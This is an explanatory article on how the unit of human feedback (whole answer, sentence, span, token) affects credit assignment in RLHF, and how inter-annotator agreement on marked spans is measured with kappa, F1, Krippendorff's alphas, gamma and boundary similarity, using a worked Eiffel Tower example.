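# How the choice of feedback unit affects reliability and credit assignment when people supervise language models

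## What is a feedback unit, and where does it enter training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, after the model has learned to predict text. The feedback unit is the piece of an answer that a single judgement applies to. A person might compare two whole answers, tick the sentences that contain a mistake, or highlight one wrong word. The choice of unit affects how far people agree with one another and which words the training makes more or less likely.

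*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate example answers. Next, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

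Annotators in this set-up supply a winner and a loser, never a number, so the reward model has to learn from differences. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores and 0.13 when the winner leads by two points. The formula has no term for part of an answer, and an annotator who rejected an answer over one wrong word leaves the same record as one who disliked all of it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) object in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that an overall preference does not show which part of a long answer had which fault.

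### One score for many words

Suppose someone asks a model about the Eiffel Tower and gets this:

> The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889 by Gustave Eiffel's company, stands in Lyon and is 330 metres tall. It is repainted about every seven years.

The tower is in Paris. The rest is right.

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the learning algorithm needs a multiplier for every token. A positive multiplier makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The usual multiplier is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. In a toy example from Lambert, two answers score 3 and 1. Subtracting their mean of 2 gives advantages of +1 and −1, and the algorithm applies each answer's advantage to all of its tokens.

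Suppose the Lyon answer is the one that scored 1, and the other is identical except that it says "Paris". Training on the Lyon answer makes "1889" less likely, though the date is correct, and training on the Paris answer makes it more likely. These opposing effects cancel exactly for the words up to "stands in", because the two texts are the same until then. After the city name the contexts differ, so the effects cancel only roughly. The remaining effect is mostly to make "Lyon" less likely and "Paris" more likely, which is why whole-answer feedback works at all. But two answers drawn from a real model seldom differ by one word, so training also changes the likelihood of a lot of unrelated material. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that a single reward at the end makes the updates noisier, and the model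 needs more samples to learn the same thing.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, defines a unit's credit as the expected final reward with the unit in place minus the expected final reward with something else in its place, holding everything before the unit fixed. The credit for "Lyon" is negative when the alternative is "Paris", and presumably about zero when the alternative is "Marseille", which is also wrong. Because credit depends on the alternative, Zhang asks researchers to state which one they are using.

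The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. Zhang puts a solution to a grade-school maths problem at around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, averaged about 23,000 on a set of competition problems. In one software-engineering set-up, agents (models that act over many turns, using tools) averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. With one score per task, a bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of good actions after it. Zhang calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter outputs, which seems fair. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) calls the gap between one outcome and an update to every token a "granularity mismatch". For agents, it splits the problem into how much credit for the outcome each action should get and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens.

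### Ways of cutting up an answer

Tokens are the finest unit available, but they are awkward to judge. Yin and colleagues list examples from Llama 3.1's vocabulary, including "Brit", "ce", "cod" and "redd". Such fragments mean little by themselves, and their contribution depends on the tokens that follow.

A segment is any continuous piece of an answer that a fixed rule or a model cuts out. The most obvious example is a sentence. Wu and colleagues also use sub-sentences, which they get by splitting sentences at commas and semicolons. Yin and colleagues use a language model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) to divide the answer. The next token is fairly easy to predict inside a phrase and harder to predict at the start of a new one, so they begin a new segment wherever the entropy passes a cutoff. Some of their segments ran to around twenty tokens.

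Reasoning steps are segments of a worked solution, often ending at a line break. A process reward model scores each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert notes that these labels concern whether the step is correct, which may not indicate whether the solution is on the right path. Deciding what counts as a step is also non-trivial, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026).

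The annotator decides where a span starts and ends, so one annotator may highlight "Lyon" and another "stands in Lyon". A claim is a single checkable statement that need not match any continuous stretch of the text. The example contains the claim "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon", although those words never appear consecutively in it.

A checklist divides up the criteria for judging a text but can leave the text undivided, a distinction Shan and Shao also make. For example, "Does the answer name the right city?" is easy to confuse with a small feedback unit because the question is narrow, but it is about the whole answer.

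The Eiffel Tower answer has exactly one fault, and its error rate depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Number in the answer | Faulty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Claim | about 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Sub-sentence | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All of these figures are correct, but the choice of unit matters because it can change which model looks better, not just rescale every model's score by the same factor. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, includes two older models, o3 and GPT-4o. By claim, o3 was very slightly more accurate, with 12.7% of its claims wrong against 12.9% for GPT-4o, but by response it was worse, with at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of its responses against 20.6%. Length probably explains part of this, since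 o3's responses averaged 7.7 correct claims against 6.8, and an answer that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. The gaps are small, though, and the response figure counts only major errors, so a difference in severity could also contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still reports both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one.

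### Four choices of unit in one training run

It is natural to talk as if a training run had one feedback unit. In fact its designers choose a unit in four places:

1. what the annotator marks or compares;
2. what the reward model learns to label or score;
3. where in the answer the reward lands;
4. what the learning algorithm treats as one action.

The unit that annotators mark need not match the unit that a reward model scores. In the system that Wu and colleagues built for long answers to factual questions, annotators highlighted spans of any length, but the reward model for factual errors labelled whole sentences. A second reward model labelled sub-sentences as relevant or not, and a third scored the entire answer for missing information. Wu and colleagues chose these coarser units because pairs of annotators seldom marked the same span boundaries but agreed reasonably well on whether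 a given sentence contained a factual error.

In that system, an annotator highlights "Lyon" in the Eiffel Tower answer, and a rule converts the highlight into a label on the first sentence. The reward model learns from many such labels. If it then labels new answers like this one correctly, it gives −1 for the first sentence and +1 for the second, before weighting, and each reward lands on the last token of its sentence. The penalty for "Lyon" therefore arrives five words late, at the end of "and is 330 metres tall". The learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), here treats every token as a separate action. To give each token its own advantage, PPO relies on a value model, which estimates from a partial answer how much reward is still to come. Whether training singles out the word the annotator highlighted depends on this value model, which annotators do not directly supervise.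 If its estimate drops sharply at "Lyon", PPO can concentrate the blame there. If the value model is poor, "1889" and "330" share the penalty for the wrong city.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for the opposite extreme, treating the whole answer as a single action. In ordinary PPO, each token is an action, but only the last one receives the reward model's score. The others receive just a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. Since partial answers earn no reward, they argue, it makes more sense to treat the answer as one action. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so in practice this means applying the same multiplier to every token, as a simpler method called REINFORCE does. In their experiments, treating the whole answer as one action preserved performance and made learning considerably faster. A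 variant that judges each answer against others sampled for the same prompt beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. These results are good evidence that treating each token as an action adds little when the only reward comes at the end. They don't settle what happens when rewards arrive after each sentence, because the argument assumes that partial answers go unrewarded.

The mismatch can also run the other way, with judgements coarser than the scores. Yin and colleagues used data in which people compared only whole answers, but their reward model scores segments. They trained it so that the average of an answer's segment scores would reproduce the human preference. Although they define an action as a segment, they divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and pass the per-token rewards to a standard PPO routine. The segment scores are therefore estimates inferred from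 people's judgements of whole answers.

Outcome reward models output a probability at every token, but Lambert explains that their training copies a single label onto each token, based on whether the final answer is right or wrong. If a response contains a reasoning mistake but still reaches the correct answer, every token is labeled "right", including those that contain the mistake.

| Method | People judge | Reward model scores | Reward lands on | One action is |
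|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Whole answer | Whole answer | Last token | A token |
| REINFORCE | Whole answer | Whole answer | Whole answer | The whole answer |
| Fine-grained rewards (factual errors) | Marked span | Sentence | Last token of the sentence | A token |
| Segment rewards | Whole answer | Segment | Each token of the segment, equally | A segment |

Results about "sentence-level feedback" or "token-level rewards" are therefore hard to compare until one knows which column the phrase refers to.

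### Convenient units and meaningful ones

Designers often choose a feedback unit for practical reasons, mainly annotators' time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on training from comparisons, had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A longer clip was much more useful than a shorter one, but much less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers settled on roughly the shortest clip for which rating time grew in proportion to length. This is a sensible way to use annotators' time, but it doesn't account for whether a clip contains a complete mistake or only part of one.

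Researchers in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and recordings, met this difficulty long before language models. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that standard units can seem objective but still produce meaningless data. Topics in a book do not begin and end at page breaks, and cutting a radio talk show into 30-second intervals may separate a question from its answer. The analyst may not know whether the units have introduced error, or how much.

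Splitting the Eiffel Tower answer at commas has a similar effect. The first sub-sentence, "The Eiffel Tower", asserts nothing and so cannot be false. The third, "stands in Lyon and is 330 metres tall", joins a false claim to a true one. Excluding the first sub-sentence raises the error rate from 25% to 33%, although the text is unchanged. Claims fit the content better, but people can count them differently too. Someone who counts "completed in 1889 by Gustave Eiffel's company" as one claim finds four claims in the answer and an error rate of 25%, instead of the 20% in the table.

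When annotators draw their own boundaries, they can avoid splitting a mistake across units. Krippendorff accepts that choosing passages while reading is natural, but objects that analysts rarely check whether a second reader would choose the same ones. Without that check, conclusions rest on "epistemologically shaky ground". For example, three annotators who find the same mistake might highlight "Lyon", "in Lyon" and "stands in Lyon", so the share of words marked as faulty is 4%, 8% or 12%. A reliability test for free spans has to give annotators credit for overlap and correct for the overlap that careless marking would produce by chance.

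## How is agreement measured when annotators draw their own boundaries?

Suppose annotator A marks "Lyon" in the Eiffel Tower answer and annotator B marks "stands in Lyon". Both have found the mistake, so their disagreement seems minor. But their measured agreement can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which common measure is used.

The simplest measure is percent agreement. Here, each of the 25 words is an item that an annotator labels faulty or fine. A and B both mark "Lyon", both leave 22 words alone, and disagree about "stands" and "in", so they agree on 23 of the 25 words, or 92%.

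That sounds better than it is. Most words in a mostly correct answer are words that nobody would mark, so two people who highlighted a word or two at random would also agree about nearly all of them. Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures for language data, gives as

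κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the agreement observed. Pe is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept the same overall rate of marking but placed the marks at random. A marked 4% of the words and B marked 12%. By chance, both would mark a given word with probability 0.04 × 0.12 = 0.0048, and both would leave it alone with probability 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.8448. Pe is the sum of the two, 0.8496, so

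κ = (0.92 − 0.8496) / (1 − 0.8496) = 0.47.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If A and B label sentences instead, both fault the first and pass the second, so kappa is 1.

It helps to keep A's mark fixed and vary B's. Overlap here is the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number at least one of them marked.

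| B marks | Words agreed | Kappa by word | Overlap | Sentences agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stands in Lyon" | 92% | 0.47 | 1/3 | 2 of 2 |
| "1889" | 92% | −0.04 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Nothing | 96% | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

Percent agreement is close to useless here because an annotator who missed the mistake agrees with A on more words than one who found it. Kappa ranks the annotator who found it higher. With sentence labels, an annotator who objects to "1889", which is correct, agrees perfectly with A because both objections fall in the first sentence. High agreement on sentences can therefore hide a disagreement about what the fault is.

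Critics of kappa point out that it can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare. James lists Gwet's AC1, a coefficient with a different formula for chance, as less sensitive to this. But AC1 seems unsuitable for marked faults, because it gives A and B 0.91 and gives A and the annotator who marked nothing a higher score, 0.96. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, defend the harsher scoring with a medical example in which 5 of 5,000 patients have a rare disease. If doctors can't agree on which 5, nobody should trust their diagnoses, however well they agree about the other 4,995. Faulty words in a good answer are similarly rare.

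### Overlap scores and the role of chance

Many recent projects skip kappa for free spans and report overlap instead. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that may bias a reader, uses kappa for whether an article contains a given kind of passage, but switches to F1 for the words marked:

F1 = 2 × words both marked / (words A marked + words B marked).

For A and B this is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. *BAIT* argues that chance agreement can't be calculated for free spans because they have no fixed set of negative items. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, makes a similar objection to Krippendorff's ordinary alpha, a relative of kappa. Ordinary alpha assumes that everyone labels the same items, but one annotator may omit a span that another marks.

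This objection is right about spans, because nobody can count the spans that both annotators considered and rejected. It is weaker for words, which anyone can count, although the count depends on how much correct text surrounds the mistake. Adding 225 correct words to the Eiffel Tower answer raises percent agreement to 99.2% and kappa from 0.47 to 0.50, while F1 stays at 0.50. Kappa gets closer to F1 as the unmarked text grows, so the choice between them matters little for rare faults in long answers.

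The definition of a match matters far more. James describes the usual practice for spans as exact matching, where a span counts as a match only if both annotators chose the same start and end. Under that rule, A and B score 0. *ClaimPT* lets a boundary be off by up to four characters, so "in Lyon" would match "Lyon", but "stands in Lyon" would not, because it starts ten characters too early. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a collection of contributions to citizen consultations, calculates the share of each span that lies inside the other and uses the smaller share, which is 1/3 for A and B.

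None of these overlap scores corrects for chance, and researchers disagree about whether they should. AgreeStat's *Analysis of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability Data*, a chapter from a handbook on agreement, argues that two people are very unlikely to pick out the same stretch of text by luck, given the effort involved. On this view, only the labels need a correction. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates chance agreement by moving each annotator's spans to random positions, keeping their number and length, and averaging the agreement that results.

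If A and B placed their marks at random in the 25-word text, A's single word would fall among B's three with probability 3/25, so the expected F1 is 2 × 0.12 / 4 = 0.06. Correcting the observed score for chance gives (0.5 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.47, which is exactly the word-level kappa. In the 250-word version, the expected F1 falls to 0.006. This fits Li and colleagues' proof that chance agreement becomes negligible in long texts with few marks.

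AgreeStat's argument holds only when marks are sparse. If two annotators each highlighted 60% of a very poor answer, they would reach an F1 of around 0.6 by chance. A team that compares agreement on good answers with agreement on bad ones needs to correct for chance agreement, or the bad answers may look easier to judge because annotators marked more of their text.

### Krippendorff's four coefficients

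Content analysts had been working on the same problem since at least 1950, when Harold Guetzkow proposed an index that compares how many units two people find. Annotators A and B found one each, so the index shows no disagreement between them. It would also show none between A and the annotator who marked "1889". Krippendorff objects that the index doesn't show what the coders counted.

The number of units is still worth checking, because people can disagree about it even when labelling is easy. In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, a study of short texts about dieting, two coders first decided how many units each response contained. They agreed on about 92% of 5,190 responses, with a kappa of 0.47 (by coincidence the same figures as in the Eiffel Tower example). Once the units were settled, kappa for the labels was 0.88.

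Krippendorff wanted coefficients that also compare where the units are and what labels they carry. All of them have the form

α = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the disagreement observed and De is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They differ in what they count as a disagreement.

Krippendorff's own example has two observers who mark spans on a stretch 76 positions long. A position could be a character or a word. Each span gets a label from 1 to 5, which could stand for kinds of fault. Between them the observers mark nine spans:

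| One observer's span | The other observer's span | Length shared |
|---|---|---|
| Length 15, label 1 | Length 15, label 1 | 15 |
| Length 15, label 1 | Length 13, label 3 | 5 |
| Length 10, label 2 | Length 5, label 1 | 5 |
| Length 5, label 4 | Length 5, label 4 | 5 |
| Length 3, label 5 | None | 0 |

U-alpha keeps each span whole and leaves out the stretches that both observers left blank. The disagreement between two overlapping spans is the length that only one of them covers, plus the shared length if their labels differ. For a span that overlaps none of the other observer's spans, the disagreement is twice its length. The second row's disagreement is 10 + 8 + 5 = 23, and the five rows total 0 + 23 + 10 + 0 + 6 = 39, or 7.8 on average. To get the disagreement expected by chance, Krippendorff takes every pair of the nine spans, ignoring who marked them and where, and in effect slides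 one past the other. The average disagreement is then 15.24, so U-alpha is 1 − 7.8 / 15.24 = 0.488.

u-alpha, with a small u, is more like kappa. It lays one observer's markings over the other's and compares them along the whole length, with "blank" as one more label. The observers differ over 36 of the 76 positions, or 47.4%. Chance would give 72.1%, so u-alpha is 0.343.

The binary version of u-alpha ignores the labels and only distinguishes marked positions from unmarked ones. The observers disagree on 26 positions, or 34.2%, compared with 51.6% expected by chance, so binary u-alpha is 0.337.

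cu-alpha compares labels only where both observers marked something. That leaves 30 positions, and the labels differ over 10 of them. Chance would give 61.7% instead of 33.3%, and cu-alpha is 0.459.

One might expect the binary figure to be higher than u-alpha, since it forgives every wrong label. It is slightly lower because with only two possible values the observers are much more likely to match by luck. U-alpha is the highest of the four partly because it averages over pairs of spans, and two of the five rows match perfectly, however short one of them is. In u-alpha the same short match counts for only 5 positions out of 76. The coefficients also rest on different amounts of text. u-alpha and its binary version use all of it, U-alpha uses the 74% that at least one observer marked, and cu-alpha uses the 39% that both marked. (Krippendorff prints 29% for the last figure, but the fraction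 given, 60/152, is 39%.)

Krippendorff adds that data like these would be unacceptable by any standard. The dataset is also very small. Mathet (2016), in *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum*, the manual for the free software that computes these coefficients, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.251 to 0.532 for u-alpha in this example. With an interval this wide, the gap between 0.343 and 0.337 is not meaningful.

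For the Eiffel Tower answer, measured in words, the binary version gives 0.47, almost the same as kappa. U-alpha gives only 0.20 because it doesn't count the 22 words that A and B both left unmarked as agreement. Their spans differ by two words, while sliding a one-word span past a three-word span gives an average difference of 2.5, so U-alpha is 1 − 2/2.5. One pair of spans is far too little to estimate reliability from, but the contrast shows how much of an agreement score can come from unmarked text.

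According to Mathet's manual, u-alpha and cu-alpha both equal Krippendorff's ordinary alpha when everyone labels the same predefined units, such as sentences. A team can therefore report agreement on free spans and on sentence labels using the same kind of scale, but equal scores may not be equally good because choosing a boundary and labelling a sentence are different tasks.

Krippendorff's measures can also treat labels as numbers on a scale. If the labels in the example were severity ratings, cu-alpha would rise from 0.459 to 0.744, because the observers never confused a 1 with a 4. This matters for feedback that grades faults as minor or major, where confusing neighbouring grades is a small error.

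The main weakness of u-alpha is that it ignores the boundary between adjacent spans. Suppose one annotator marks two adjacent sentences as two separate faults and another marks the same text as a single fault. Both u-alpha and word-level kappa treat this as perfect agreement, even though the two sets of marks could lead to different training if each span carries its own penalty. The difference does affect U-alpha, which keeps spans whole. None of the four measures allows overlapping spans from the same annotator, so they can't directly handle a sentence marked as both false and irrelevant. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) calculated unitized alpha separately for each label, which is a sensible solution when the overlapping spans have different labels.

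The other difficulty is that u-alpha weights disagreements by length, so missing a 20-word passage counts 20 times as much as missing a single wrong word. Krippendorff intends these coefficients for questions about the volume of text, which makes them suitable for a fault like padding. They are less suitable for factual errors, because the most serious problem in the answer, "Lyon", is only one word long.

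### Gamma: find the matching spans, then compare them

Mathet and colleagues built gamma for cases in which a short span matters as much as a long one. Measuring how far two people disagree about a fault requires deciding which of their marks refer to the same fault, so gamma does both together. It adds up the disagreement for each possible way of pairing the annotators' spans and keeps the one with the lowest total.

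For two spans u and v, the cost of a difference in position is

d(u, v) = ( (|start(u) − start(v)| + |end(u) − end(v)|) / (length(u) + length(v)) )².

A completely different label adds 1. Leaving a span without a partner also costs 1.

"Lyon" and "stands in Lyon" start two words apart, end at the same word, and have a combined length of 4 words. The penalty for pairing them is (2/4)² = 0.25. Leaving both unpaired would add a penalty of 2, so gamma pairs them. "Lyon" and "1889" are seven words apart at each end, so the penalty for pairing them would be (14/2)² = 49, and gamma leaves them unpaired for a penalty of 2. Mathet and colleagues define disorder as the total penalty divided by the average number of spans per annotator. That average is 1 here, so the disorder is 0.25 when B marks "stands in Lyon" and 2 when B marks "1889".

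The last step is the correction for chance:

γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder.

No simple formula gives the expected disorder, so the software creates random annotations and averages their disorder. With a single text, it cuts an annotator's markings at a random point and swaps the two parts, which changes the spans' positions but keeps their lengths. With several texts, it can compare one annotator's marks on one text with another annotator's marks on a different text. Mathet and colleagues recommend the second method when the data allow it, because when a text lacks a certain fault, the reason is usually the text itself and not chance. Li and colleagues object to shifting spans in a circle, as the first method does and as Krippendorff did in an early version of U-alpha. They argue that the result depends on where the marked passages lie.

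If, for example, the random annotations had an average disorder of 1.8, gamma would be 0.86 for "stands in Lyon" and −0.11 for "1889". The first value seems to fit the common-sense view that A and B found the same thing better than a kappa of 0.47 does.

This tolerance also lets gamma pair spans that do not overlap. Mathet and colleagues defend this with the example of a company name followed by its stock symbol, where one annotator marks the name, another marks the symbol, and both mean the same company. But the formula gives any two adjacent spans a position penalty of exactly 1, whatever their lengths, and the penalty for leaving both unpaired is higher. If one annotator faults the first sentence of an answer and another faults the second, gamma therefore counts a poor match instead of two missed faults. That may be right for named companies, but it seems too lenient for factual errors,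 since neighbouring sentences often contain unrelated claims. A team that uses gamma should look at some of the pairs it produces.

Mathet and colleagues tested gamma on artificial annotations with steadily more errors. As boundaries moved further from their original places, gamma fell smoothly from 1 to about 0.1, while u-alpha and word-level kappa sometimes rose. When simulated annotators split spans into pieces, gamma fell, while u-alpha, cu-alpha and word-level kappa stayed at 1. The results on splitting are convincing because they follow from how the measures work. The comparison with u-alpha on shifted boundaries needs more caution, because Mathet and colleagues designed the test themselves, on the assumption that short spans matter as much as long ones. They also used an earlier formula for u-alpha, which squares lengths in the observed disagreement; Krippendorff's revised formula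 does not.

Strangely, squaring the lengths could give annotators a worse score when their spans lined up better. Two annotators who marked the same 100 positions with different labels scored worse than two whose differently labeled 100-position spans were offset by 20, because 100² is more than 80² + 20² + 20². With plain lengths, the comparison is 100 against 120, so the better-aligned pair has the smaller observed disagreement.

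Gamma can also help show whether annotators disagree about boundaries or labels, because researchers can calculate it with and without labels. *ConspirED* (2025), a dataset about conspiracy theories, reports somewhat higher gamma with labels than for boundaries alone, and attributes the difference to one annotator's habit of marking longer spans. Clearer instructions can fix such a habit more easily than a dispute about content.

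### Measures for boundaries

When annotators divide an entire answer into segments, such as reasoning steps, they can disagree only about where the boundaries go. WindowDiff, a standard measure of this disagreement, slides a window along the text and records how often two annotators have a different number of boundaries inside it. A score of 0 means perfect agreement. The window is usually half the length of an average segment, so a boundary that is slightly off affects only a few windows.

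Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, finds several faults in WindowDiff. It penalises errors less near the start and end of a text, it favours segmentations with few boundaries, and its result can depend on which annotator one treats as the reference. Fournier's alternative counts the edits needed to turn one set of boundaries into the other. Adding or deleting a boundary repairs a full miss, and moving one a short distance repairs a near miss. Boundary similarity is then

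B = 1 − (full misses + weighted near misses) / (full misses + near misses + matches).

With more than one type of boundary, the formula also includes a penalty for confusing the types.

Fournier illustrates this with eleven lines of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", which a hypothetical reader divides after lines 2 and 5. If a second reader omits one of these boundaries, there is one match and one full miss, and B is 0.5. If the second reader places one boundary a line too early, the near miss counts as half a miss and B is 0.75. If the second reader adds a third boundary, B is 0.67. WindowDiff, reversed so that 1 is perfect, gives 0.78 in all three cases. An earlier edit-based measure from *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (Fournier and Inkpen, 2012) gives 0.9 in all three, because it divides the errors by the number of possible boundary positions.

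That division is the same mistake as counting every unmarked word as an agreement, and the resulting error can be large on real data. Fournier used the two edit-based measures to calculate a chance-corrected coefficient for groups of students who had split chapters of the novel *The Moonstone* into segments. The coefficient was between 0.83 and 0.94 with the older measure, but between 0.18 and 0.40 with boundary similarity. The lower figures are more believable because the students differed widely in how often they placed a boundary.

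WindowDiff remains in use. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check how consistently two people divide comments on student essays into separate points. The paper also reports F1 for the boundaries, leaving out places where neither person put one because counting them would inflate the score. This is good practice for anyone who divides a model's answers into steps before judging them.

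Boundary measures are a poor fit for highlighted faults. If the two ends of each highlight are treated as boundaries, A and B agree on the end and differ by two words on the start. Their boundary similarity is 0.33 if that difference is too large to count as a near miss, and 0.75 if it counts as a near miss with half a penalty, so the choice of tolerance more than doubles the score. The basic version of the measure also doesn't account for which side of a boundary is faulty.

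### Choosing a measure for feedback data

James's guide roughly pairs kappa or ordinary alpha with labels on fixed items, F1 with spans, WindowDiff or a related measure with dividing a text, and gamma with tasks where annotators choose the number, position and labels of the units. According to the guide, many consider boundary edit distance more robust than WindowDiff or gamma when boundaries are fuzzy. The guide's table of measures omits Krippendorff's unitizing coefficients, including cu-alpha, which does something that none of the listed measures does directly.

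For feedback on a model's answers, it seems more useful to start from what one wants to know:

| Question about the feedback | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do annotators fault the same sentences? | Kappa or alpha on sentences | Whether they object to the same thing |
| Do they highlight the same words? | Kappa or F1 on words | Whether adjacent marks are one fault or two |
| Do they find the same number of faults? | Guetzkow's index | Whether the faults are the same |
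| Do they pick out the same passages as wholes? | U-alpha | Short faults, which long ones outweigh |
| Do they treat the same stretches of text as faulty? | u-alpha, binary version | Whether adjacent marks are one fault or two |
| Where both object, do they name the same kind of fault? | cu-alpha | Faults that only one of them marked |
| Do they find the same faults, give or take the boundaries? | Gamma | Unrelated faults that sit side by side |
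| Do they divide the answer into the same steps? | Boundary similarity | Which steps are faulty |

A project often needs two of these measures. When highlights are converted to sentence labels, as in Wu and colleagues' system, agreement on the labels matters because the reward model learns from them, while agreement on the spans shows whether the annotators had the same fault in mind. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* similarly reports unitized alpha and a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlap, calculating both for the original spans and again after converting them to sentences.

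Scores from different measures are not comparable, and the labels used to interpret one measure may not apply to another. A widely used scale calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". James warns that F1, WindowDiff, boundary similarity and gamma have no such standard scale, because their values depend so much on the task, the size of the units and the tolerance for near matches. *ConspirED* calls its overall gamma of 0.57 moderate, but that label means little on its own. Its comparison with a gamma of 0.54 from an earlier project on fallacies is more informative, though the tasks differ. James also asks researchers to report confidence intervals, and the interval in Krippendorff's example supports this advice.

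Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. James describes this as the difference between reliability and validity. If two annotators both believe that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1890, they will both mark the correct date, "1889", as an error and agree perfectly. Only a check against an outside source would reveal their mistake.

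## How closely do people agree on where a fault lies?

People who highlight faults in a model's answer rarely highlight exactly the same words. They agree much more on which sentences contain factual errors, provided they have a source to check. When they highlight whatever they like or dislike, measured agreement can be close to zero. It is then hard to tell whether they disagree or have marked different things.

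### Checking answers against a source

Wu and colleagues gave their annotators a good chance of agreeing. They chose 15 people after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task. Each annotator saw a question, Wikipedia passages for checking the model's answer, and an answer written by a person. The researchers asked for highlights that were as short as possible and covered one piece of information each. Annotators labeled each highlight irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable or incoherent. The researchers then counted "inconsistent" and "unverifiable" as factual errors and merged the other three labels into one group.

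Two people annotated each of 300 answers. They agreed far better on fixed segments than on exact boundaries, with a segment counting as faulty if a highlight touches it:

| Fault | Unit | Raw agreement | Share of units faulty | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition, incoherence | Sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Factual error | Sentence | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

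The raw percentages come from Wu and colleagues, who didn't correct them for chance. The kappas are estimates based on how common each fault was in their data. For example, 32% of the sentences used to train the reward model for factual errors contained one (1,600 of 5,011). Chance agreement is then 0.32² + 0.68² = 56.5%. Raw agreement was 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.82.

These estimates are rough. The first two shares come from the reward models' training data, which may differ from the 300 answers that two people marked. For irrelevance and the faults grouped with it, the researchers dropped highlights shorter than five words from the training data. This exclusion hardly affects the estimate, because kappa would still be 0.65 if 60% of sub-sentences were faulty. For factual errors, they left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.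 If the 92% agreement figure includes those sentences, the true share of factual errors is below 32% and kappa is lower. Kappa would be 0.75 with a share of 20%, and 0.69 with 15%. A kappa of 0.7 to 0.8, which is still good agreement, therefore seems a safer guess than 0.82.

Disagreement about relevance can also appear as disagreement about factual errors, because annotators did not check irrelevant material for such errors. If one annotator marks a false sentence as irrelevant and another marks it as false, only the second records a factual error, although both object to the same sentence.

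Annotators couldn't highlight missing information in the answer, so they marked which sentences in the Wikipedia passages the answer should have used. The 85% measures whether they agreed that something was missing, which is easier than agreeing on what was missing. Kappa for missing information is the lowest of the three because annotators called three-quarters of the answers incomplete, so two people would agree 62.5% of the time by chance.

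### Highlighting likes and dislikes

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked for more personal judgements. Annotators imagined asking an AI assistant to do something demanding, such as design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. They read two answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and highlighted what they liked or disliked. For each highlight, they ticked reasons from a list of 20 for likes or 19 for dislikes. They then chose the better answer.

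All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. Their kappa for choosing the better answer was 0.47, but their agreement on the exact spans and the reasons was negligible.

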